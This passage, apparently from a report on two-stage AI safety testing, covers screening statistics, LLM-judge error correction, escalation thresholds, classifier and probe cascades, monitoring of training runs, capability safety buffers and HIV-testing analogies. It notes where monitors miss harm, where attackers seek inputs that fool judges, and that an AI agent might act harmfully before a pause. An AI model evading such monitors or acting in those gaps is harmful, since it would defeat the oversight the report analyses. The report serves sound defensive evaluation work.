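The correction assumes that only the test result affected which cases were checked. A developer who read passed transcripts only after users complained would break this assumption, because those transcripts are more likely to be harmful than the others that passed.

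The corrected estimate also becomes unstable when reviewers find few misses. In the same example, if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. One cancer would make it 87%, and none would make it 100%. Cronin and Vickers also found this problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single miss would have reduced it to 70%.

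Using a weaker check for the passed cases causes a related problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers used a different standard, based on seeing no evidence of a clot. A developer does much the same thing if it has experts read the flagged transcripts and an LLM judge recheck the passed ones. Any misses the judge shares with the screen will then count as correct passes.

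### How much a spot check can show

Reviewers can remedy this by reading a random sample of the passed transcripts, but the sample has to be large. In the running example, the screen passes 9,415 transcripts, 10 of them harmful. If reviewers read 500 at random, they have about a 58% chance of finding no harmful ones.

Finding no harmful transcripts in a sample of those that passed the screen only puts an upper limit on the share that are harmful. If that share is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* harmless transcripts in a row is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 500, the limit is 0.6%, or about 56 of the 9,415 that passed. The screen could therefore have missed 56 harmful transcripts even if the check found none, which would put its sensitivity at 62%.

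Finding harmful transcripts in the sample doesn't establish the test's sensitivity either. One harmful transcript implies about 19 among all those that passed and a sensitivity of 83%, while two imply 38 and a sensitivity of 70%. The true sensitivity is 90%, but no result of this check would give that estimate. To bring the upper limit down to 10 misses, reviewers would need a sample of about 2,400 transcripts, a quarter of everything that passed, with no harmful ones among them. At ten minutes each, that is 400 hours of reading.

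The uncertainty is far greater for whole models. If a developer fully assessed three models that its screen had passed and found none of them dangerous, up to 63% of passed models could be dangerous, at 95% confidence.

The rule of three also limits what a clean result on a safety benchmark can show. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that answers none of them harmfully could still answer similar prompts harmfully up to 0.57% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%, so the result is useful evidence. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of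 the higher rate only to about 44%.

Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms and that, for rare ones, evaluators should improve the test rather than add prompts. If a red-teaming campaign succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single attempt would provide strong evidence, and a failure would divide the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur chose these rates only as illustrations.

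Reviewers can also improve the sample by stratifying it, which means dividing the cases into groups and drawing at random from each. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes a study of children screened for rheumatic heart disease. Researchers gave the reference test to every child who screened positive and to a stratified random sample of those who screened negative. They then used statistics to estimate the reference test results for the remaining children.

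A developer could divide the passed transcripts by score in the same way. If 8 of the 10 misses were among the 10% of passed transcripts that scored closest to the cutoff, reviewers who read 500 of those would find about four misses, versus an average of about 0.5 in a random sample of 500 from all passed transcripts. Reviewers would still have to sample the low scores, because they know least about the harmful transcripts that scored far below the cutoff.

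*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar method, importance sampling, to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The researchers sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often gives harmful ones, and weight them to correct for the difference. An answer that is 100 times as likely to come from the unsafe model as from the original counts for a hundredth. This needs far fewer answers than plain sampling, but it only works if the unsafe model produces the same kinds of harm as the original, and a judge still has to decide which answers are harmful.

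### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Sometimes a developer needs to know how much harm there is rather than where it is. The screen flagged 5.85% of transcripts in the example, although only 1% were harmful. The flagged share is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper:

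base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's figures, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085/0.85, which is 1%.

This estimate is correct only because the example uses the exact error rates. If the developer assumed a specificity of 96%, the estimate would be 2.2%, and at 94% it would be below zero. The developer would need about 1,800 harmless transcripts with human labels to measure the specificity to within one percentage point. An error in the sensitivity matters much less when harm is rare. Assuming a sensitivity of 70% instead of 90% would give an estimate of 1.3%.

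Researchers have recently applied the correction to LLM judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often items in different scientific reviews were similar, with GPT-5.4 labelling 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. It got three of the 94 dissimilar pairs wrong, so its true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That range may be acceptable for estimating how often something common occurs, but it would be too wide for a harm that occurs 1% of the time. The researchers included this uncertainty in their margins of error, but they still had to assume that the error rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs.

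Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, asked when the corrected estimate is more precise than one based only on the human labels. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough to make it more precise on human votes comparing chatbots, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. This standard is particularly hard to meet when harms are rare. By their formula, if people label a random sample from the running example, the corrected estimate has nearly seven times the variance of a direct count of the harmful transcripts in that sample.

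The correction makes more sense when a developer already has a large set of labels and wants to reuse it. Lee and colleagues show that reusing the labels is valid even if the base rate has changed, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not. But these often do change. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the judge's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 16.5% when the agent used its memory. If 1% of the responses written with memory were harmful, a developer who corrected the count with error rates from responses written without memory would estimate that about 14% were harmful.

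Correcting for a judge's errors is riskier still when comparing models, because its error rates can differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. When this number is small, the correction magnifies every error in its inputs. For one judge marking biology answers, it was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better one below the worse one with high confidence. Fiedler advises first checking the judge separately on each model, which requires some of the labelling that the correction was meant to save.

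A developer may also want to certify that harm is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a share of flags, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty about the judge. If the limit is 2% harmful, the example's screen should flag 6.7% of transcripts when exactly 2% of them are harmful. With perfectly known error rates and 10,000 transcripts, the cutoff for certification would be about 6.3%, so a flagged share of 5.85% would pass. If the developer had estimated the error rates from 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless transcripts, the cutoff would fall to about 5.5%, and 5.85% would fail. Most of the difference between the two cutoffs comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

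### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels a large set of outputs, and people label a small random sample from the same population. The sample shows how far the judge's average is from the truth:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small sample

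Suppose people read 2,000 transcripts and find 24 harmful ones (1.2%), while the judge flags 121 of the same 2,000 (6.05%). The judge therefore overestimates the harmful rate by 4.85 percentage points. If it flags 5.85% of the large set, subtracting 4.85 points gives an estimated harmful rate of 1.0%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but it may be imprecise. With the example's error rates, the number of false alarms varies so much from sample to sample that the estimate's variance is nearly five times that of an estimate from the human labels alone. Later versions solve this by weighting the judge's labels. The best weight here is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 1.17%, almost the same as the human count.

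Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that when machine labels are plentiful, the share of human labels a judge can save is approximately the squared correlation between human and machine scores. (They compare pairs of systems, so their scores are differences between two systems.) In the running example, the squared correlation is 0.13, so a developer who labelled everything by machine could get the precision of 1,000 human labels from about 870, a modest saving.

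*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can do better than this if people label a random sample and both they and the judge answer only yes or no. It also proves that the saving is at most half when the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. In a safety test, this condition holds when the share of outputs that the judge labels correctly is no higher than the share that are safe. The example meets it easily, because the screen labels about 95% of transcripts correctly and 99% are harmless. A high agreement rate therefore does not mean that a judge will save much work.

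Experiments have mostly found modest savings too. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) added Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements to 30 human labels in a test of search results. This cut the standard error by 21%, about as much as using 48 human labels would have. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If its errors were evenly balanced, using its judgements would save only about 13% of the human labels.

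Prediction-powered inference also requires human labels from the population that the developer wants to measure. Labels from last year's model are unsuitable because the harm rate may have changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the harm rate has changed, but it fails if the judge's error rates have changed. A new model may change both, so labeling a fresh sample of its outputs is safer.

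The limit of one half no longer applies when the judge's accuracy exceeds the share of outputs that are safe, and adding a second automated test can make the judge that accurate. If the developer treats the example's two-test sequence as a single judge, the squared correlation rises from 0.13 to 0.76, and the judge saves about three-quarters of the human labels. This again assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the second test wrongly confirms 40% of the screen's false alarms, the saving falls to a quarter.

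## Where should the threshold between the tiers be set?

A developer can make almost any screen miss fewer harmful cases by lowering the score at which a case goes to the second test, but reviewers then read more harmless ones. The best cutoff for single outputs depends on the consequences of missed cases and extra review, which a developer can estimate at least roughly. When the screen is used on whole models, the best cutoff depends mainly on how far a model could improve before its next full test.

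### The cost rule

A review prevents harm only if the case is harmful and the second test recognises it. The developer should therefore send a case on when:

probability of harm × sensitivity of the second test × cost of a miss > cost of review

Suppose ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $10, a missed harmful transcript does $1,000 of damage on average, and the second test has a sensitivity of 95%. Review breaks even when the probability that a transcript is harmful is 10/(0.95 × 1,000), or about 1.05%. In the running example, about 15% of the flagged transcripts are harmful, so reviewing one prevents about $146 of damage on average. Reviewing a passed transcript prevents only about $1, because about 0.1% of them are harmful.

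Nobody knows exactly what a miss costs, but a rough estimate is often enough. In this example, reviewing only the flagged items makes sense if a miss costs between about $70 and $9,900. A miss that let through working instructions for a biological weapon would cost far more, so the developer should run a second test on every item. In practice, that means building a second test cheap enough to use on all of them.

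Most screens produce a score rather than a yes or no, so the developer can apply the rule more finely. Suppose the scores sort the 10,000 transcripts into five bands:

| Score | Transcripts | Harmful | Probability of harm | Damage prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60 | 48 | 80% | $760 |
| High | 125 | 27 | 22% | $205 |
| Medium | 400 | 15 | 3.8% | $36 |
| Low | 940 | 8 | 0.9% | $8 |
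| Very low | 8,475 | 2 | 0.02% | $0.22 |

The screen flags the 585 transcripts in the first three bands. At $10 a review, that cutoff is right if a miss costs $1,000. If a miss costs more than about $1,240, reviewers should read the low band too. That would more than double their work and find about eight more harmful transcripts.

The rule must use the second test's sensitivity on cases like the one in question. If that test catches only half of the harmful transcripts in the low band, because those are the subtle ones, a miss would have to cost about $2,350 for reading the band to break even. The rule counts only the damage that a review prevents directly. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring transcripts loses money by this measure, but the developer still needs to do it to find out how much the screen misses.

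The developer can estimate the probability of harm by having people label some transcripts from each band and counting the harmful ones, although the lowest bands need a lot of labels. This is safer than relying on the judge's own confidence. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested how well language models could predict which of two answers people would prefer. On one set of comparisons, GPT-4-turbo's confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high.

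### When the number of reviewers is fixed

Developers often have a fixed number of reviewers rather than a price per review. Their best option then is to review the highest-scoring transcripts first and work down until time runs out. If reviewers have time for 185 transcripts, they can finish the top two bands, which contain 75 of the 100 harmful transcripts.

The budget then determines the cutoff. A budget that runs out before the medium band makes sense only if a miss costs less than about $280. A developer that thinks a miss costs $1,000 should hire more reviewers, because each extra $10 review would prevent $36 of damage on average.

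A fixed budget also makes the screen less sensitive as traffic grows. If the number of transcripts doubles to 20,000 and the mix stays the same, the same 185 reviews cover all 120 transcripts in the top band and 65 of the 250 in the next. About 110 of the 200 harmful transcripts then reach a reviewer, or 55% instead of 75%, without anyone deciding to accept more misses. A developer that reports only how many transcripts it reviewed, or what share of them were harmful, would not notice, because the number stays at 185 and the share rises from 41% to 59%.

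### Two cutoffs and a grey zone

With two cutoffs, a developer can act automatically on the highest scores, ignore the lowest and send only those in between to review. Some breast-screening programmes similarly use an AI score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram.

To place the cutoffs, the developer needs one more figure, the cost of acting against a harmless user. Suppose wrongly blocking someone costs $100 and the second test has a specificity of 98%. If *p* is the probability of harm, the expected cost of each choice in dollars is:

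- **Pass the case:** 1,000*p*
- **Review it:** 10 + 50*p* + 2(1 − *p*), where the last two terms are the reviewer's own misses and false alarms
- **Block it automatically:** 100(1 − *p*)

Review costs the least when *p* is between about 1.3% and 59%. The developer would block the top band automatically, accepting 12 wrongful blocks, and send the 525 transcripts in the next two bands to reviewers.

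If a wrongful block costs $1,000 instead, perhaps because it closes a paying customer's account, the grey zone runs from about 3% to 94%. People would then have to review the top band as well. The upper cutoff therefore depends heavily on what the developer does when it believes a case is harmful. Withholding one answer requires much less certainty than banning a user or reporting them to the police.

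### Escalating with a guaranteed error rate

The second test can also be a stronger AI judge. Jung and colleagues worked out how to set a confidence cutoff for a cheap judge so that its verdicts meet a chosen standard of agreement with people. Cases below the cutoff go to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the case stays undecided.

One study measured an AI judge's confidence by showing it examples of different people's preferences and asking it to answer as each person might. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low. This method cut GPT-4-turbo's average calibration error from about 22 percentage points to under 10.

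To set the cutoff, they used a calibration set of a few hundred comparisons that people had labelled. Suppose the developer wants at most 10% disagreement, and wants the procedure to achieve this at least 90% of the time:

1. The developer starts with a very strict cutoff, so that the judge decides only the cases it is most confident about.
2. It counts the disagreements with people and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the judge decides 200 cases and gets 12 wrong, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the cutoff is acceptable.
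3. It lowers the cutoff a little and repeats the calculation. If the judge now decides 300 cases and gets 27 wrong, the observed rate is 9%, but the upper limit is about 11.5%. The developer goes back to the last acceptable cutoff.

Accepting the second cutoff just because 9% is below 10% would have been careless. Jung and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4-turbo on comparisons of summaries, and it met a 90% agreement target in only 47.5% of 1,000 trials. Treating the judge's confidence as accurate met the target in 42%, and their own method, which used a cascade of three judges, met it in 90.8%.

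However, the cascade decided only 55.7% of the summary comparisons. On comparisons of chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, it decided 63.2% and needed its most expensive judge for only 17.5% of those. People disagreed with one another more often on the undecided cases, which suggests that its abstentions were justified. But if the cascade left 36.8% of the running example's 10,000 transcripts undecided, as it did with the chatbot comparisons, people would have to read about 3,700 transcripts, which would take over 600 hours.

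The savings depend on how strict the target is. GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people on 77.8% of the chatbot comparisons. A cascade with a target of 80% agreement cost 21.5% as much as GPT-4-turbo alone and decided 77.6% of cases. Raising the target to 85% raised the cost to 65.5% and lowered the share decided to 60.9%. Both cascades simulated only one person. With five simulated people, the cascade cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once. Its reported saving of about 40% is relative to asking GPT-4-turbo five times.

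The method guarantees overall agreement, which can be high even for a judge that misses every harmful transcript, so a developer using it for safety would have to guarantee a low miss rate separately. To be 90% confident that a judge misses no more than 5% of harmful transcripts, the developer would need to test it on at least 45 harmful transcripts and find no misses. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, finding 45 means labelling about 4,500 random transcripts.

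The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating the method on answers from some chatbots and using it to judge answers from others. It still met its target more than 90% of the time. This result is encouraging for a developer screening a new model, but less relevant to attacks, because attackers look for inputs on which the judge is confidently wrong.

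### Cascades in deployed safeguards

Safeguards that run while a model is answering have to be fast as well as accurate, so developers arrange automated tests in a cascade. The average cost per case is:

cost of the first test + share of cases escalated × cost of the second test

If the first test costs 1% as much as the second and escalates 5.85% of cases, the cascade costs about 7% as much as running the second test on everything.

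The first test can now require almost no extra computation. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input while the model runs, so no second model has to process the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a simple probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word). The model itself needs roughly 54 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation.

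*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with a grey zone. A probe examines every case, and cases that score between two cutoffs go to a language model that uses more computing power. The developer controls how much extra computing power is used by moving the cutoffs closer together or further apart, much as a fixed review budget limits reviewers' hours. A developer that narrows the zone to save money relies on the probe alone for more of the doubtful cases.

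Another way to choose a cutoff is to start with how many false alarms users will tolerate. In tests on requests related to weapons of mass destruction, *Constitutional Classifiers++* set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks got through. The probes did about as well as much larger classifiers. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and a determined attacker would adapt to the probes.

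Even a refusal rate of 0.1%, far below the 5% false alarm rate in the running example, may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 900 of those. It would also refuse about 100,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its refusals would be correct. That accuracy may be tolerable if a refused user loses only one answer, but it would be far too low for banning people, so any such penalty would need a second test.

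The later stages use most of the resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor for the company's own training runs and tests. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass concerns to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. If investigating an activity took as much computing power as the activity itself, that would be enough to investigate about a fifth of everything the models did. Most review budgets are much smaller, and the size of this one probably reflects how much harm OpenAI thinks a miss could do.

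### How large should a safety buffer be?

The cost rule is not much help with whole models, because developers have too few cases to estimate the probability that a model with a given score is dangerous. Instead, they set the alert threshold below the capability threshold. This gap, called the safety buffer, has to cover measurement error and the progress that models make between full tests.

METR's time horizon is a convenient scale for working out the first part. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If progress continues at that rate:

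alert threshold = capability threshold / 2^(months between full tests / 3.6)

Suppose a developer decides that a model with a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous without stronger safeguards, and runs a full test every six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests. The alert threshold should therefore be 40 hours divided by this factor, or about 12.6 hours. If a model scores just below that today, its successors would reach about 40 hours by the next full test.

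The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months (METR, 2026). The table gives the alert threshold for the same 40-hour line at both rates.

| Months between full tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.7 hours | 22.4 hours |
| 6 | 22.1 hours | 12.6 hours |
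| 12 | 12.2 hours | 4.0 hours |

A developer that set its alert at 22 hours under the old trend and still tests every six months now has too small a buffer. It would have to lower the alert to about 12.6 hours or test every three months. The best public models have already reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and at the current rate they would reach 40 hours in two months.

The buffer also has to cover the time needed to run a full assessment and build safeguards. If the assessment takes a month and the safeguards take another three, the buffer has to cover ten months of progress instead of six, and the alert threshold falls to 5.8 hours.

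### Allowing for measurement error

Time horizon estimates are also uncertain. In January 2026, the upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times before METR added more tasks. To allow for an error of 2.3 times, a developer would have to lower the alert threshold further, from 12.6 hours to 5.5. Long tasks matter most for a 40-hour line, but at that time METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

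*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tested how much these human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the alert between about 11 and 14 hours. The horizons were less stable: counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

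A systematic error matters less if the developer chose the 40-hour line by studying what models with a measured horizon of 40 hours could do, because the same error then affects both the line and the new model's score and largely cancels out. If the developer instead reasoned that a dangerous project takes a person 40 hours, the error doesn't cancel and the buffer has to cover it.

The arithmetic also assumes that multiplying the horizon by a given factor is equally hard anywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that this is false for short tasks. In results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single release could cross a buffer between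 5 and 20 minutes. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship is close to what METR assumes, so the calculation is more trustworthy for thresholds measured in hours.

A buffer that allows for both progress and measurement error can be too large to be useful. Allowing for ten months of progress and a measurement error of 2.3 would put the alert at about 2.5 hours, which leading models passed long ago. Every new model would trigger it, so the screen would save no work. The developer would do better to test more often, prepare safeguards in advance or measure more precisely than to keep lowering the alert.

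### Triggers based on progress and on the calendar

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two triggers, a fourfold gain in effective compute and a six-month limit. Only the first adjusted automatically to faster progress. Time horizons grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months at the March 2025 rate of progress, and they grow by a factor of 3.2 at the current rate.

Microsoft's six-month cycle has the same weakness, although the 3.2 figure overstates it. METR's trend describes the best new models, whereas the six-month check covers models already in use, whose abilities grow only through fine-tuning, better tools and similar improvements. This growth is probably slower than progress at the frontier, but it has no well-established doubling time. The 3.2 figure applies more directly to a developer that releases new models in quick succession and fully tests only some of them.

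Under its framework, Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its buffer is no longer adequate. Tying the buffer to the pace of progress is the right principle, but the framework makes these changes optional. It also describes the buffer's purpose but not its size, so outsiders can't calculate whether a recent acceleration should have changed it.

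Google can also reduce measurement error for one danger, AI that speeds up AI research. For most dangers, it has to allow for outsiders who put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers did. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can also judge how close a model is to the threshold by how much AI is speeding up its own work.

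An alert is more useful if it triggers preparations as well as another test. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this with its rule-out evaluation for automated AI research, a set of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Once a model could do these tasks, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have met or nearly met its next security standard by then. If the danger began at a 40-hour horizon, a model with an eight-hour horizon would be about 16 months away from it at the older rate of progress and about eight months away at the current rate.

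### Moving an alert threshold after a model crosses it

Google's framework allows a developer to move an alert threshold that a model has reached. Doing so may correct a mistake, or it may remove a protection that is about to be needed.

The buffer arithmetic helps to tell these apart. Suppose a model scores 15 hours, above the alert of 12.6, and experts conclude that it is not yet dangerous. Their conclusion is no reason to move the alert, because nobody expected a model at 15 hours to be dangerous. The alert exists because, at the current rate, the model's successors would reach 40 hours in about five months, before the next full test.

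The developer might have a good reason to move the alert if the closer assessment showed that the 40-hour line was in the wrong place. For example, experts might find that the dangerous work depends on skills that time horizon doesn't measure, and that the line should have been at 80 hours. The alert could then rise to about 25 hours with the same buffer. Alternatively, the developer could keep the line at 40 hours, raise the alert to 20 hours and run full tests every 3.6 months instead of every six. If it raises the alert without changing either the line or the schedule, it accepts more risk.

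Even corrections made in good faith will tend to raise the alert threshold. Experts look closely at a model when it sets off an alert, so they often discover that the threshold was too low. They rarely discover that it was too high, because a dangerous model that scored below it would not get a close look. Because of this verification bias, a series of reasonable decisions could raise the threshold too far. A developer can guard against this by fully assessing an occasional model that scored below the threshold, and by writing down in advance what evidence would justify a change.

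### When the review is inconclusive

Some cases remain unresolved after the second test, and the default determines what happens to them. If a flagged transcript waits in a queue until a reviewer reaches a verdict, the default is to let the activity continue, so a long queue has the same effect as a high cutoff.

For whole models, Anthropic's 2025 policy had the opposite default, which was to add safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra, a model it was developing in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, even though it had not established that Astra had reached the threshold.

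Later that month, OpenAI described a default for individual activities too. If its monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive a top-priority alert. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The cost rule shows when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose 15 of every 100 such alerts are real and each pause wastes $50,000 of computing time. Pausing at every alert is worthwhile if a real violation would do more than about $333,000 of damage that a pause could prevent. But the 30-minute investigation is also a further test. If staff can dismiss 60 of the 85 false alarms in that time, 15 of the remaining 40 alerts are real, and pausing for those 40 is worthwhile if a violation would do more than about $133,000 of such damage.

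The deadline prevents an activity from continuing indefinitely while staff investigate a difficult case, and it puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. But the rule still depends on people who are under pressure to keep a training run going and might accept a weak explanation as conclusive. It also leaves time for damage, since OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern, and an activity could therefore continue for about an hour before anyone pauses it. If an AI agent could do serious harm in that time, it would be safer to pause the activity automatically and let staff restart it once they have ruled out a violation. In the example, this would mean 100 pauses instead of 40, but each of the 60 extra pauses would last only until staff dismissed the alert.

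## What does two-stage testing in medicine teach?

Doctors can often check a test result against the patient's later health, a check AI developers mostly lack. Such checks have exposed different weaknesses in HIV testing, prenatal blood screening and mammography, and each weakness has a counterpart in AI safety.

### HIV: a second test that misses more than the first

Laboratories in the United States diagnose HIV with up to three tests. Tsoi, Vail and colleagues (2026), in *HIV Testing*, the current New York State guideline, recommend this sequence:

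1. An immunoassay detects antibodies against HIV and also p24, a protein from the virus itself that appears before the antibodies do.
2. If the result is reactive (positive), a differentiation test checks for antibodies again and distinguishes HIV-1 from the much rarer HIV-2.
3. If the differentiation test is negative or unclear, a nucleic acid test checks for the virus's genetic material, RNA.

The sequence starts with a very sensitive test because a missed infection has serious consequences. Tsoi and colleagues therefore treat every reactive screening result as preliminary.

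From 1989 to 2014, the recommended second test was usually the Western blot, an older and more specific antibody test. Over those years, manufacturers improved the screening tests to detect p24 and the earliest antibodies, but the Western blot still detected only a class of antibody that appears later. Someone infected a few weeks earlier could therefore correctly screen positive and then get a false negative on the Western blot.

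*Detection of Acute HIV Infection in Two Evaluations of a New HIV Diagnostic Testing Algorithm* (Geren, Moore and colleagues, 2013) measured how often this happened. In one evaluation, 37,876 people at clinics and community sites had the newer screening test, and 654 had reactive results. A differentiation test found antibodies in 555 of them. Among the other 99 people, 55 had HIV RNA in their blood, which meant they had been infected very recently. The older confirmatory tests (the Western blot or a similar antibody test) were negative for 37 of these 55 people and indeterminate for seven.

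Even with the newer differentiation test, 55 of the 99 negative second results were wrong. The test detected about 91% of the infections that the screen had flagged, but about 93% of the people with a reactive screen were infected. When nearly everyone who takes a test has the condition, even a modest miss rate makes a negative result unreliable. These people were at high risk of HIV. In a low-risk population, a larger share of reactive screens would be false alarms, so a negative second result would be more trustworthy.

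The people the antibody tests missed were also among the most infectious. In a Phoenix emergency department, Geren and colleagues found that patients with very recent infections had a median of about 3.6 million copies of the virus per millilitre of blood, compared with about 27,000 in patients with established infections.

Calling the Western blot a "confirmatory test" made the problem worse. NEJM Journal Watch (2013) pointed out that doctors might therefore take a negative result as proof that a patient was uninfected. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) dropped the Western blot from the recommended sequence the following year. *Laboratory Testing for the Diagnosis of HIV Infection* (Branson, Owen and colleagues, 2014) lists among the reasons that the test gave false negatives early in infection and misidentified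 most HIV-2 infections as HIV-1.

### How laboratories settle conflicting HIV results

The current sequence has a fixed interpretation for almost every combination of results.

| Screen | Differentiation test | RNA test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Positive | Not needed | HIV infection |
| Reactive | Negative | RNA found | Very recent infection |
| Reactive | Indeterminate | RNA found | HIV infection |
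| Reactive | Negative or indeterminate | No RNA found | Usually a false alarm by the screen |

The main exception in the last row is a repeated indeterminate result that might indicate HIV-2. If the laboratory's RNA test covers only HIV-1, the laboratory should send the sample for an HIV-2 test or repeat the whole sequence on a new blood sample in two to four weeks. CDC's *Technical Update for HIV Nucleic Acid Tests Approved for Diagnostic Purposes* states that "a test sequence should not end with an indeterminate result". APHL's *Suggested Reporting Language for the HIV Laboratory Diagnostic Testing Algorithm* (2025) advises laboratories to list every test and its result, and to report the overall interpretation as pending until the sequence is complete.

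The RNA test can detect infection as early as 10 days after exposure, compared with 18 for the laboratory screen, but it can also miss infections. Drugs that treat or prevent HIV can reduce the virus to undetectable levels, and a few people suppress it without drugs. When a doctor orders the RNA test second, CDC therefore recommends following a negative result with the antibody test. CDC also cites cost and slower results as drawbacks of the RNA test. ADLM, a professional body for laboratory medicine, has nevertheless published a proposal for a two-step sequence ending in an RNA test, because many patients never complete all three steps.

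England has a different safeguard. In its *Flowchart for HIV screening and confirmation (accessible version)*, updated in December 2025, the second stage includes another combined antigen and antibody test alongside a typing test, so it can detect a recent infection even if the typing test misses it.

Testing in sequence doesn't help if the screen is done too soon after infection to detect it. In August 2026 the New York guideline added a recommendation that doctors who suspect a very recent infection order the screen and the RNA test together, without waiting for the first result. Doctors accept the extra testing because the screen is most likely to miss an infection at this stage.

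### The AI counterpart of the Western blot

A similar conflict arises when a model outscores experts on biology benchmarks but a trial finds no significant uplift. The Active Site trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose evaluators initially thought AI was equally likely to double those odds or make no difference. If such a trial wrongly finds uplift 5% of the time when there is none, a negative result should lower the probability they assign to a doubling from 50% to about 40%. Calling the trial "confirmatory" would make that result sound much more conclusive than it is.

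The problem is less severe for transcripts when harm is rare. In the running example, only 15% of flagged transcripts are harmful, so a transcript that the second test clears is harmless about 99% of the time. A developer should worry more about a cleared transcript when most of the flagged ones are harmful.

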